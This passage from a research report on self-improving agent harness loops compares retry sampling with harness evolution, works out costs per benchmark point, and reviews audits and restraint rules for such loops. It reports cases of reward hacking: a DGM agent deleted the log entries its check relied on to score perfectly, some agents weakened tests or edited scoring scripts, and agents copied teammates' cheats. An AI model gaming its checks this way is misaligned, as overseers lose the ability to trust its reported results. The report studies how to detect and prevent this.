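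The starting harness was very weak, which explains both halves of this result. It allowed only 12 turns, and the agent usually used them to reread long files that filled its context. Extra attempts failed in the same way. Retrying helps when failures are partly due to chance, but when the same obstacle stops every attempt, it helps to improve the harness instead.

### Five attempts against five rounds

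Wang and colleagues ran the direct comparison on the corrected edition of Terminal-Bench. Each method got a budget of five: five attempts per task in the starting harness, or five rounds of AHE with one attempt per task in each. In *parallel sampling* the attempts are independent. In *sequential refinement* each attempt starts with a summary of the one before. They also tried rewriting the harness separately for each task. The table gives averages over three models and all 89 tasks:

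| Method | No tests available | Tests available | Tests available, any of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Parallel sampling's 82.0% is the share of tasks where at least one of five attempts passes, since the tests are used to pick the winner, while harness evolution's 69.7% is how often a single attempt passes. When any success counts for both methods, harness evolution scores 79.0%, and parallel sampling's lead shrinks from 12.3 points to 3. If equally good methods get different results on a fifth of the tasks, as assumed earlier, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a 3-point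 lead could be chance.

The budgets are also equal only for these 89 tasks. On the next 89, parallel sampling would again need five attempts per task, while the evolved harness would need one. Wang and colleagues left out the cost of editing the harness because it was small compared with the cost of the attempts, and they note that including it would only strengthen their conclusion. That is true of the comparison they ran, but longer use would favor the harness if it had improved at all.

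In ordinary use, nobody has the official tests for a new task, so no one could use them to pick the winner. The results without tests partly answer this objection. When the model judged its own five attempts and chose one, parallel sampling still gained 4.1 points and helped all three models. Harness evolution didn't help on average, and with GPT-5.4 the pass rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

But that experiment removed the tests from both methods, and a harness loop needs them more than sampling does. A company would normally have tests for old tasks and none for new ones, so it could evolve the harness with tests and then run it without them. The closest figures for that situation are 69.7% for harness evolution with tests and 72.3% for sampling without them. Sampling scored slightly higher, even though the evolved harness was scored on the same tasks used to evolve it. On the 34 held-out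 tasks, as reported earlier, evolution gained nothing.

Sampling without tests also takes many extra attempts for each additional task solved. Four extra attempts on each of 100 tasks solve about four more tasks, which is nearly 100 attempts for each. Without tests, doubling the number of attempts didn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.7% with five parallel attempts and 73.6% with ten. With tests, its score rose from 84.8% to 88.7%. The additional attempts contained more correct solutions, but the model couldn't reliably identify them without tests.

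Simple methods also compete with loops that rewrite a program instead of a harness. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two simple sampling methods, giving each $20 to improve known mathematical bounds. The sampling method in which each attempt builds on earlier ones matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on most of the problems.

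### Games, where editing the harness won

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on long games when they compared a separate harness for each game with sequential refinement in a fixed harness.

On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, both methods could make up to 2,000 moves per game. When the agent could edit everything, GPT-5.6 Terra's average score rose from 21.1 to 38.2, in line with the rise from 43.3 to 77.5 already reported for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus's score rose in 19 games and fell in 4, so a few lucky games can't explain its gain. When the agent could edit only its notes, Opus averaged 59.3 and Terra 25.9, so edits to tools and written procedures accounted for more than half of each model's gain.

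The budget counts only moves in the game. Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 130 times, but that computation neither used up the budget nor lowered the score. In one sliding puzzle, Opus finished all eight levels whether or not it could write tools. On the last level, it needed 133 moves when it could edit only its notes, but 20 when it could write tools, because it wrote a program that searched for a solution. Scores rose by about 80%, while the number of levels completed, which doesn't depend on using fewer moves, rose by 38% for Opus and 37% for Terra. The improvement is real, but runs with the same number of moves don't necessarily cost the same amount of money.

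The second set of games has a stricter budget. In EdgeBench, an agent has 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a complex game, such as the dungeon game NetHack or a theme-park simulation. The clock keeps running while the loop edits the harness and the agent sits idle. The final average over five games was 13.3% higher with harness editing for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% higher for GPT-5.4. Averaging the published scores at earlier times shows when the editing paid off:

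| Hours elapsed | Opus 4.8, fixed harness | Opus 4.8, edited harness | GPT-5.4, fixed harness | GPT-5.4, edited harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.4 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 44.8 | 48.8 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| 6 | 45.9 | 51.9 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| 12 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

On a two-hour budget, GPT-5.4 would have done much better with the fixed harness. It broke even at about four hours. The evidence is thin, with five games and two runs of each, and the theme-park game accounts for nearly three quarters of GPT-5.4's final gain.

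The break-even formula may explain why games differ from Terminal-Bench. Writing a tool has a one-time cost, and the tool saves a little each time the agent uses it. In a game with hundreds of moves, the agent can recover that cost before the game ends. A Terminal-Bench task offers far fewer chances to reuse a tool, and the next task may need a different one. The game results are therefore good evidence that an agent benefits from building tools during a long job, but they don't show that a harness evolved on some tasks is worth its cost on others.

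### From under a dollar to over $500

*Evo-Bench* compares the price of different proposers. It calculates the cost of a run with model $m$ as

$$C_m = \frac{1}{10^6} \sum_r \left( n_r^{\text{in}} p_m^{\text{in}} + n_r^{\text{cr}} p_m^{\text{cr}} + n_r^{\text{cw}} p_m^{\text{cw}} + n_r^{\text{out}} p_m^{\text{out}} \right)$$

The sum runs over all calls $r$ to the proposer. Each $n$ is a number of tokens, and each $p$ is the public list price per million tokens on July 10, 2026. The four kinds of token are new input, input read from the provider's cache (which stores text the model has already processed), input written to that cache, and output. Dividing the resulting costs by the held-out gains gives rough prices per point:

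| Proposer | Cost of the run | Held-out gain | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $500 | 16.6 points | over $30 |
| GLM-5.2 | under $40 | 13.8 points | under $3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | under $40 | 11.8 points | under $3.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | under $1 | 9.4 points | under 11 cents |

The last few points of improvement cost more than the average point. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.8 points more than GLM-5.2 and cost at least $460 more, which is over $160 for each additional point. Each proposer was run only once, so the 2.8-point difference is uncertain.

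The formula leaves out the cost of the executor and the model that grades the answers, which makes the cheap proposers look much cheaper than they are. One evaluation on the visible tasks takes 224 attempts, because *Evo-Bench* runs each of the 32 general tasks three times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 15 evaluations, or 3,360 attempts. If each attempt cost just one cent, the executor would add $34 to DeepSeek's bill and raise its price per point from under 11 cents to about $3.70. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 evaluations would add $45 to a bill of more than $500, so its price per point would hardly change. DeepSeek's points would then be about nine times cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, rather than the almost 300 times that the formula gives.

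The costs also exclude running the finished harness. An agent that can search the web will probably take more steps per question than one that can't, and if the harness has many users, those steps could soon cost more than the search that produced it.

### Points that are cheap because they are empty

Gaming a benchmark is often cheaper than solving it. The ALFWorld harness that never called the model spends nothing on model calls, so its cost per point would be lower than that of any harness that uses the model to solve the tasks. A loop that selects for low cost as well as a high score could even favor such shortcuts, because looking up an answer avoids the cost of the tokens used for reasoning.

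The choice of which points to count therefore matters more than a more precise estimate of spending. Suppose one search costs $100 and raises the training score by 20 points, while another costs $200 and raises it by 10. The first costs $5 per point and the second $20. If a held-out verifier confirms only 2 of the first search's points but all 10 of the second's, the first costs $50 per confirmed point and the second still costs $20. The ALFWorld controller also completed most of the held-out games, so even its cost per held-out point would be misleading, and someone would have to read the code.

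Comparing costs reveals gains that come only from spending more, which a held-out check misses. A harness that makes five attempts at every task will usually keep its gain on new tasks and under a stricter grader, because the additional solutions are correct. The higher cost is the only sign that the starting harness could have achieved the same gain with five attempts per task.

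## Audits of recorded self-improvement runs

When a loop saves every version of its harness, people can audit those versions afterward for edits that corrupt the results, without running any task again. An audit can reveal faults that the score doesn't show, such as a results program that drops failed attempts. But the findings depend heavily on the auditor's judgment, and a bad edit doesn't always raise the score.

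### A perfect score from a disabled check

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case, a coding agent called DGM that edits its own program and keeps an archive of past versions, any of which can become the parent of a new one. Over 80 rounds, DGM's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

In a side experiment, the researchers used the loop to try to fix a fault in the underlying model. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. A check searched the agent's logs for signs of this and gave each version of the agent a score from 0 to 2, based on three tasks.

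One version reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits but still had the fault. Against its instructions, it had removed the log entries the check relied on. A loop that returned its best-scoring version would have returned this one. Zhang and colleagues discovered the problem by inspecting the agent and its edits.

They had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. But the agent's own program produced the log entries, so the agent could defeat the check without seeing the code. Audits can have the same weakness. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of commercial coding harnesses in which agents could change or delete their own logs. An auditor therefore needs records that the harness can't alter.

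### Five roles and seven obligations

For an audit of hundreds of edits, the auditor needs a definition of what counts as tampering. Wang, Zhang and Shao examine all the edits from one iteration together and ask whether any of them breaks an obligation, meaning a condition that the results must meet to be trustworthy. They label each case with the obligation and with the part of the loop where the failure occurs:

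- *Execution* loads, configures and runs a version of the harness.
- *Evaluation* turns its output into scores or judgments.
- *Selection* decides which versions to keep.
- *Recording* stores versions, results and decisions.
- *Propagation* passes versions, records or memory on to later iterations.

The table lists the seven obligations. The examples show how the bug-repair loop from the beginning of this report might break them.

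| Obligation | What must be true | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | The harness reports the share of attempts that finish as the share of bugs repaired |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the result it stands for | The program saves an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the real figure |
| Procedural integrity | Each step follows the prescribed procedure | The loop reruns only the failed tasks and keeps the better result |
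| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | The agent opens the hidden tests |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their required contents | An edit weakens a test |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to the right version and run | A new version receives an old version's score |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | The results omit projects on which the agent ran out of time |

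An auditor can apply these labels by comparing the code before and after the change. The labels don't depend on what the model intended or on whether the score went up, so a programming mistake can count as tampering. The paper describes tampering more narrowly, as a change that raises measured performance without a matching gain in ability.

The definition can also miss reward hacking. The Harmony Harness loop got a perfect score for insecure code without altering its grader, so an audit for broken obligations might well have passed it.

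### How well models find planted tampering

Real edits come without reliable labels, so Wang, Zhang and Shao planted labeled examples in recorded changes from three self-improving systems. GPT-5.6 Sol added one to five pairs of edits to each change. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation, so an auditor couldn't succeed just by recognizing GPT-5.6 Sol's style. A simple classifier using only the words in the code reached 56.2% accuracy, little better than guessing.

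Auditors did two tasks. In one, they judged whether a marked passage was tampering. In the other, they had to find the tampered lines themselves in the complete change. The table gives results for five of the models, with the total cost of each test:

| Auditor | Accuracy on marked passages | Cost | Tampered edits found | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | $96.80 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
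| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | $2.90 | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | $64.60 | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | $51.80 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120.40 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | $9.90 | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |

Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate on marked passages, but Luna came within a point of it at 3% of the cost. The models differed more when they had to find the edits themselves. Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, while Sol missed about half as much at 31 times Luna's cost.

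Wang, Zhang and Shao also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on similar examples. After training, it flagged 83.4% of the tampered edits and 81.2% of the benign ones. On marked passages, its F1 score, which combines the share of tampering found with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 43.8% to 69.6%. A model that always answered "tampering" would score about 67%, only slightly less.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both edits in each pair, so the labels depend on it having followed its instructions. People checked the quality of only a subset. The researchers also modeled the planted edits on tampering they had already recognized in real runs, so the test provides little evidence about kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

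### What the auditor found in real runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao then gave Luna the published records of five systems' main runs, one iteration at a time. ADAS has a model write new agent programs, and AFlow searches for better sequences of model calls. DGM is the agent described above. HyperAgents also lets the loop edit the procedure that produces its improvements. ScientistOne automates research and doesn't evolve a harness, but its agents change the files and settings they work with.

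| System | Iterations (approximate) | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 130 | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 450 | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 140 | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 55 | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 115 | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Luna reported broken obligations regardless of the score, so these percentages don't measure how often a loop gained points by cheating. The figure for HyperAgents happens to be close to the 73.8% that *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reported for kernel optimizations, but that study counted gains in a public score that did not appear in a hidden one.

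The findings also fall in different parts of the loop. Luna placed 59% of the HyperAgents findings in evaluation, 42% of the ADAS findings in execution, and 30% of the DGM findings in recording. Wang, Zhang and Shao conclude that an audit limited to one part of the loop would miss a lot. That is reasonable, but the percentages are unreliable because, in the test with planted edits, Luna named the right part of the loop for only about 54% of the tampered edits it found, and the right obligation for about 61%.

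For the same reason, the published labels can't show how common any particular trick is. Shah and Kathrotia summarize the audit as showing that self-improving agents frequently weaken tests, suppress error codes or edit scoring scripts, but a person would have to read the individual findings to know how often each happened.

### How many findings could be false alarms

Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted benign edits. That sounds low, but an iteration can contain many edits, and one false alarm is enough to count the whole iteration as tampered. If an iteration contains $n$ benign edits and no tampering, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one finding is

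$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^n$$

With ten edits, this is about 48%. The formula also gives the number of benign edits per iteration at which false alarms alone would produce each published rate:

| System | Iterations with a finding | Benign edits needed to explain the rate |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% | 3 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 5 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 15 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 20 |
| ADAS | 84.6% | 29 |

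All of these numbers are possible for a change that spans several files. Part of the difference between the systems may therefore come from how much code each changes per iteration. A longer change gives Luna more chances to raise a false alarm, but it also gives the loop more chances to tamper, so the length of the changes can't show whether false alarms or tampering explain the difference.

The calculation is only a rough guide. The planted benign edits resemble tampering by design, and ordinary edits, such as renaming a variable, would probably cause fewer false alarms. But the 6.3% covers only the planted edits. The test ignored anything else Luna flagged in the recorded change, because nobody knew whether those flags were right, so the false alarm rate for a complete, real change is unknown. Luna also misses some tampering, which would make the published rates too low.

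The ADAS results don't fit independent false alarms well. If such alarms averaged 1.12 per iteration, about 31% of iterations would have none, but only 15% did. Perhaps most of the programs ADAS generated share a feature that Luna flags, or perhaps Luna tends to report about one problem per request. The first explanation could mean either that tampering was real and widespread or that Luna made the same mistake a hundred times.

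Wang, Zhang and Shao manually inspected a sample of Luna's findings from the real runs to see whether its performance on planted edits carried over. They give no confirmation rate in the main text, and the published percentages count every finding Luna reported, so the percentages are best read as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look.

In *EvilGenie*'s more thorough procedure, a person makes the final decision on any case flagged by at least one of five model judges, the hidden tests or a check for edited test files. Human review would also be practical for the five systems, because Luna reported only 774 findings in total. Checking a random 100 would show, to within about 10 percentage points, what share is correct. Reading some unflagged iterations would give an idea of how much Luna missed.

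### What remains in the final agents

To find out whether tampering persists, Wang, Zhang and Shao traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run and counted the findings among them. The final agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Some findings entered in the first ten iterations and remained until the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. The same count isn't possible for ADAS because its records don't show which version descended from which.

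Findings would accumulate in the same way even if tampering had no effect on which versions the loops selected, because each version inherits its parent's code. At the average rates, any agent would collect 5.2 findings over five or six changes in HyperAgents and 3.5 over three changes in DGM. Versions would also inherit edits that Luna had flagged by mistake. To learn whether tampering helps a version survive, researchers would have to compare the rate of confirmed findings between versions that had descendants and versions that did not.

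An agent with flagged edits can still be better at programming tasks. The best agent that DGM evolved on SWE-bench Verified solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a separate programming benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent solved 19.0%. The flagged edits may still contain real faults, for example in how the agent keeps its logs, but those faults are unlikely to explain gains of this size on another benchmark and another model.

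### Fixes for failures that never happened

Some edits persist because they don't affect the score, so the loop has no basis for removing them. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the correct choice is usually to make no edit. A proposer reads records of a simple board game and can add guards, small pieces of code that repair or block moves. One guard blocks "special-rule violations", which in this game can only mean an illegal castling move. The loop's score is the share of games with no remaining failure.

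Five models each made 12 attempts in three conditions:

| Records shown to the proposer | Runs that added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Some games contain a real castling violation | 60 of 60 |
| All moves are legal, with no particular pattern | 0 of 60 |
| All moves are legal, but some games repeat a square | 15 of 60 |

In the last condition, every move was labeled legal and the score was already perfect. The proposers that added the guard still wrote that repeated moves broke a rule. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 cases and two models produced none, so the 25% rate is not typical of proposers in general.

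Real board games often have rules about repetition or occupied squares, and the models probably assumed that this game did too. Other patterns, such as moves that always went to the corners, led to no invented violations in 180 runs. Stating that the rules were complete reduced the count from 15 to 0, as did asking for guards that the records justified instead of saying that the games had failed.

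The invention came back when the proposer worked in a loop that could only add guards. The instructions no longer assumed that there were failures, and the proposer could see that the score was perfect. Even so, 11 of 60 runs had the useless guard after four rounds. The outcome depended on the rule for accepting edits:

- The loop that accepted any edit that did not lower the score let the guard into those 11 runs.
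- A loop that required a higher score, tested on records with some real failures, let it into 2 of 60. In both, the proposer had bundled it with useful fixes.
- On the same records, a loop that required the proposer to cite a real failure that the guard would prevent never accepted it, but still adopted the useful fixes in all 60 runs.

The first loop accepted the guard in about 5% of the rounds where a run did not already have it. If that rate stayed constant, 64% of runs would have the guard after 20 rounds. The true figure is probably lower, because some models seldom or never propose it. A loop that can also delete guards could remove it later. In a related experiment, models removed a useless component 88% of the time when the researchers simply asked them to look again.

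Wang, Chen and colleagues don't consider this reward hacking, because the guard only adds clutter, without raising the score or changing how well the agent plays. But the guard is harmless partly because its code was fixed in advance and blocks only castling. A proposer that wrote its own code to enforce the imagined rule could block legal moves.

An auditor should therefore check the records rather than accept the proposer's explanation as evidence that a failure occurred. The auditing model's findings may need the same check, because asking it to list the tampered edits could suggest that there must be some, much as the mention of failed games did here. Researchers could test this by giving Luna changes that people have confirmed to be clean, with both neutral and leading instructions.

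In another experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues, models added security defenses in 59 of 60 runs on supposedly harmless material. That rate was misleading because some of the material contained real attack text. In a corrected comparison, the models added defenses in 12 of 60 runs when harmless material used security-related words and in 9 of 60 when it used ordinary words, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

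### Auditing while the loop is running

An audit after the run can't stop later versions from building on a bad edit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that audits candidates during the search. When a candidate passes its evaluation, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged candidates can't become parents. Vesper evolves algorithms rather than harnesses, but the same arrangement could work for harnesses.

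An auditor that misses a quarter of the tampering would give only limited protection. If a loop produced ten cheating candidates and the auditor caught each with 74.9% probability, at least one would get through 94% of the time, assuming independent errors. That candidate's inflated score could then make it a likely parent. Over many rounds, the loop would also tend to select the kinds of cheating that the auditor misses. The final harness would still need a held-out verifier.

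A flagged version that is blocked also stays in the loop's history, where a proposer can read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it, even when it was labeled "rejected". The habit carried over to new problems with no earlier submissions to look at, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

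Vaid's agents were solving tasks rather than editing harnesses, but a proposer that reads its loop's full history, as Meta-Harness's does, could pick up a rejected cheat in the same way. Removing rejected cheats from that history might prevent this, but the proposer would also lose the evidence that they were rejected.

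## Experiments with rules that restrain the loop

An audit can show that a loop accepted a bad edit, but not how to prevent more of them. Several research groups have therefore changed the loop's rules and measured whether the finished harness does better on held-out tasks. These experiments also help explain the gap between search and held-out scores. If banning a kind of edit lowers the search score but raises the held-out score, edits of that kind were probably fitted to the search set.

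### Smaller edits and a limit on tokens

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) restrains both the proposer and the selection. A new version of the harness may combine three or four edits at first but only one by the final rounds, which makes it easier to tell which edit changed the score. The proposer receives a history of earlier edits and their effects. If progress stalls, one of the two versions in each round must include a change to a part of the harness that the loop has not yet explored.

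The selection has four rules:

- A critic, itself a language model, reads each edit before any task runs and rejects task names, answers and other content specific to the benchmark.
- The score may not fall below the best so far by more than the difference between repeated runs of the unchanged starting harness.
- Token use may grow only if the score grows too.
- If a component's recent edits have produced no gain, the loop marks it for deletion (pruning).

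For the token rule, let $\Delta S$ be the gain in score and $\Delta C$ the relative increase in tokens. A gain that exceeds the noise must also satisfy

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta S$$

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the constants allow a version to use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional success in 178 attempts. In the first round, the loop accepted a version with 7 more successes, although it used 130% more tokens. It rejected a similar version with 3 more successes and 26% more tokens because a difference of 3 successes is within the noise.

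Xia and colleagues evolved a harness on one benchmark in each of three fields, then ran it unchanged on five other benchmarks with their own tasks and grading. With Claude Opus 4.8 as executor, it raised scores on all five by 1.8 to 4.7 points. The largest gain on a search set was 14.1 points, with Gemini 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but that harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The rules therefore don't guarantee that a gain carries over in full, although the starting score of 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified left less room to improve.

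To find out what the rules contribute, the researchers removed them in groups. The loop searched 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, and they tested the results on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of office and professional work:

| Loop | Search set | Held-out legal tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
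| No restraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without the selection rules | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Without the proposer rules | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| All rules | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestrained loop gained 3.4 points on the search set and an average of 0.6 on the three other benchmarks. With all the rules, it gained 1.1 points on the search set and 3.9 on the others. The published confidence intervals suggest a standard error of about 0.8 points for the three-benchmark average, so the restrained loop's lead of 3.3 points is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks. The 1.7-point loss from removing the proposer rules is less certain. Xia and colleagues repeated the search with all rules and got 43.7 instead of 43.6, but they report no repeats of the other variants.

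The four loops score within half a point of each other on the held-out legal tasks. The benefit of the rules appears only on other benchmarks, so the unrestrained loop had probably fitted its harness to the legal benchmark as a whole rather than to particular tasks. Harnesses from older loops in the same experiment also suggest this kind of fitting. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that restates the benchmark's grading scheme without naming any task. A loop called TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions, some of which apply only to marked-up revisions of legal documents. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can't reveal this fitting, just as they couldn't reveal the LiveMath shortcut.

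The experiment removed whole groups of rules, so it can't show what the shrinking edit limit, the critic or the pruning does alone. The critic had little direct effect in the coding run. It rejected one of 38 candidates, because the proposer had named the wrong component, not because the edit was specific to the benchmark. In the legal run, the loop accepted edits from only 4 of the 32 versions it evaluated, so most of the filtering there came from comparing scores and costs.

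Xia and colleagues report a 30% token saving over unrestrained evolution, but the figures in the table work out to 36%. The final harness still uses 55% more tokens than the starting one, and they did not test the starting harness with equal computation. Some of the 3.9-point gain could therefore come from test-time scaling. The unrestrained loop used more tokens, so extra tokens can't explain the lead over it.

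Another possible explanation is that the harness learned to raise the grader's scores without improving the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash graded the legal tasks and helped grade two of the three other benchmarks. But simulators grade the engineering design work, and the harness still gained 4.3 points on a second engineering benchmark (95% interval 1.1 to 12.1).

### A ban on task-specific edits

*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on restricting what an edit may contain. The proposer may not write a task's identifier, the name of a test or a private function name anywhere in the harness, and it may not write code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. Before each edit, it must assess whether the change would help with a software library it has never seen.

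HarnessCompass makes two other changes to the loop. After a failed task, it prompts the executor to report what was difficult about the harness and keeps only the reports that the record of the attempt supports. It also evolves code and written advice in two separate copies of the harness, then merges useful edits from the weaker copy into the stronger one.

The loop could use 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the other 450 were held out. GPT-5.4 was both executor and proposer:

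| Loop | Rounds | Search set | Held-out tasks | Gap between the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% | |
| AHE | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% | 5.9 points |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 2 | 62.0% | 58.4% | 1.2 points |
| Ban and executor feedback | 12 | 66.0% | 55.8% | 7.8 points |
| Full HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% | 3.2 points |

HarnessCompass beat AHE by 5.7 points on the held-out tasks. If the two harnesses get different results on a fifth of the tasks, as assumed earlier, this difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the finished HarnessCompass harness is probably better. The result is weaker evidence about the ban's effect, because the two loops differ in several other ways.

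In the row with executor feedback, the held-out score fell by 2.6 points and the gap grew to 7.8, even though the ban was still in force. The fall could be due to chance. If it is real, the loop fitted its 50 tasks without naming any of them. The number of rounds also rose from 2 to 12, and a longer search could cause overfitting by itself. A fair test would run the same loop with and without the ban for the same number of rounds.

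Such a test also needs several searches for each rule. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) set the criteria for its held-out check in advance and ran three searches with each of two methods. The newer method improved the harness in all three of its searches, and the older method improved it in one. If the methods were equally good, the newer one would still get three of the four successes by chance one time in five.

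Rules about content can also miss shortcuts that contain no answers. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate agent to reject edits that copy failed questions and their answers into the harness. Most of its gain on Syn-Ledger still depended on the planted clues, because a preference for short file names contains no answer for that agent to detect.

### Self-Harness and its held-out tasks

*Self-Harness* reports some of the largest held-out gains. On its held-out Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, the pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% with MiniMax M2.5, from 23.8% to 38.1% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and from 42.9% to 57.1% with GLM-5.

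The proposer in *Self-Harness* never sees the held-out tasks, but the acceptance rule uses them. *Self-Harness* runs every edited harness on both the held-out tasks and the tasks the proposer sees, and keeps an edit only if the number of successes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. The held-out tasks therefore serve as a validation set, and because there is no third set, *Self-Harness* doesn't measure performance on tasks that played no part in the search. It reports gains on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, which is less impressive than it sounds because the rule rejects any edit that lowers either score.

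The Terminal-Bench percentages correspond to 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each. Out of 42 attempts, successes rose from 17 to 26, from 10 to 16, and from 18 to 24. An edit that does nothing has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing the rule, because each of the two scores has about an even chance of not falling. Over many candidates, the loop accepts lucky edits along with useful ones, so a gain of six successes is weak evidence of improvement.

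Selection can't explain the best results on AppWorld, where GLM-5's pass rate on 90 held-out tasks rose from 41.1% to 77.8%. But the same model's gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 48.5% to 50.0%, is only one additional success in 66 attempts. *Self-Harness* used 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so running the finished harnesses on the other 400 would test whether the gain holds on unused tasks.

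### Hiding the check from the proposer

*Self-Harness* illustrates the main difficulty with restraints, which is that a check the loop uses to accept edits becomes part of training, as any validation set does. Hiding the questions from the proposer only partly solves this problem.

*TAME* (2026) measured how large that part is. Its loop edited prompts and used the same validation set for 100 decisions. With 10 questions per category, the validation set overstated the gain by 0.068 when the editor could see the questions and by 0.046, about two thirds as much, when it could not. With 40 questions per category, the overstatement was about 0.01 in both cases, which was indistinguishable from zero. Enlarging the set therefore reduced the overstatement more than hiding the questions did.

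*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) varied how much the proposer could see while it improved a harness for understanding videos. The average gap between validation and held-out scores was 2.0 points with the least information, 2.9 with records of the attempts and 3.2 with multimodal feedback as well. Proposers that could read the questions also quoted them in their code more often than chance would predict. But withholding information has a drawback, as the text-classification experiment by Lee and colleagues showed.

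A loop can still benefit from a validation set. *VACE* (2026), which alternates between training the model and editing its harness, got higher average test scores when edits had to pass a validation check than when the loop accepted every edit. But Ding and colleagues found that choosing by validation score does not reliably prevent overfitting, and very small sets can be badly misleading. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a stress test in which a loop used the same 20 examples to propose and accept edits. The average gain on those examples reached 24.4 points, but the gain on 100 test examples was smaller. The format changes in CHASE's archive become part of the search in the same way.

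The alternative is to monitor a held-out set without using it to accept edits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) does this and gives the agents in its loop no details of the test failures. In its largest experiment, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out cases, which the paper presents as evidence of generalization. The procedure is right, but a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, so the test is too small to support that conclusion.

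### Veritas and its four accepted edits

*Veritas* shows how few edits may survive a strict rule. It is a harness that writes verifiers, so its loop selected for agreement with official verdicts instead of solved tasks. A program first rejected any edit that named a task or a benchmark, and the loop then tested the rest on validation tasks. Over 32 rounds with one proposed edit each, *Veritas* kept four:

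| Rounds | Who proposed the edits | Rule for keeping an edit | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | A model | Average agreement improves and no benchmark gets worse | 2 of 11 |
| 12–25 | The researchers | The gain on one benchmark exceeds the noise and a second run agrees | 2 of 14 |
| 26–32 | The researchers, except for one edit | A significance test chosen in advance, with a confirming run | 0 of 7 |

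The researchers designed 20 of the 32 edits, so this is only partly a case of self-improvement. Only the first two accepted edits, both general principles for writing verifiers, affect the benchmarks on which *Veritas* reports its main results. The loop accepted them without a significance test or a second run.
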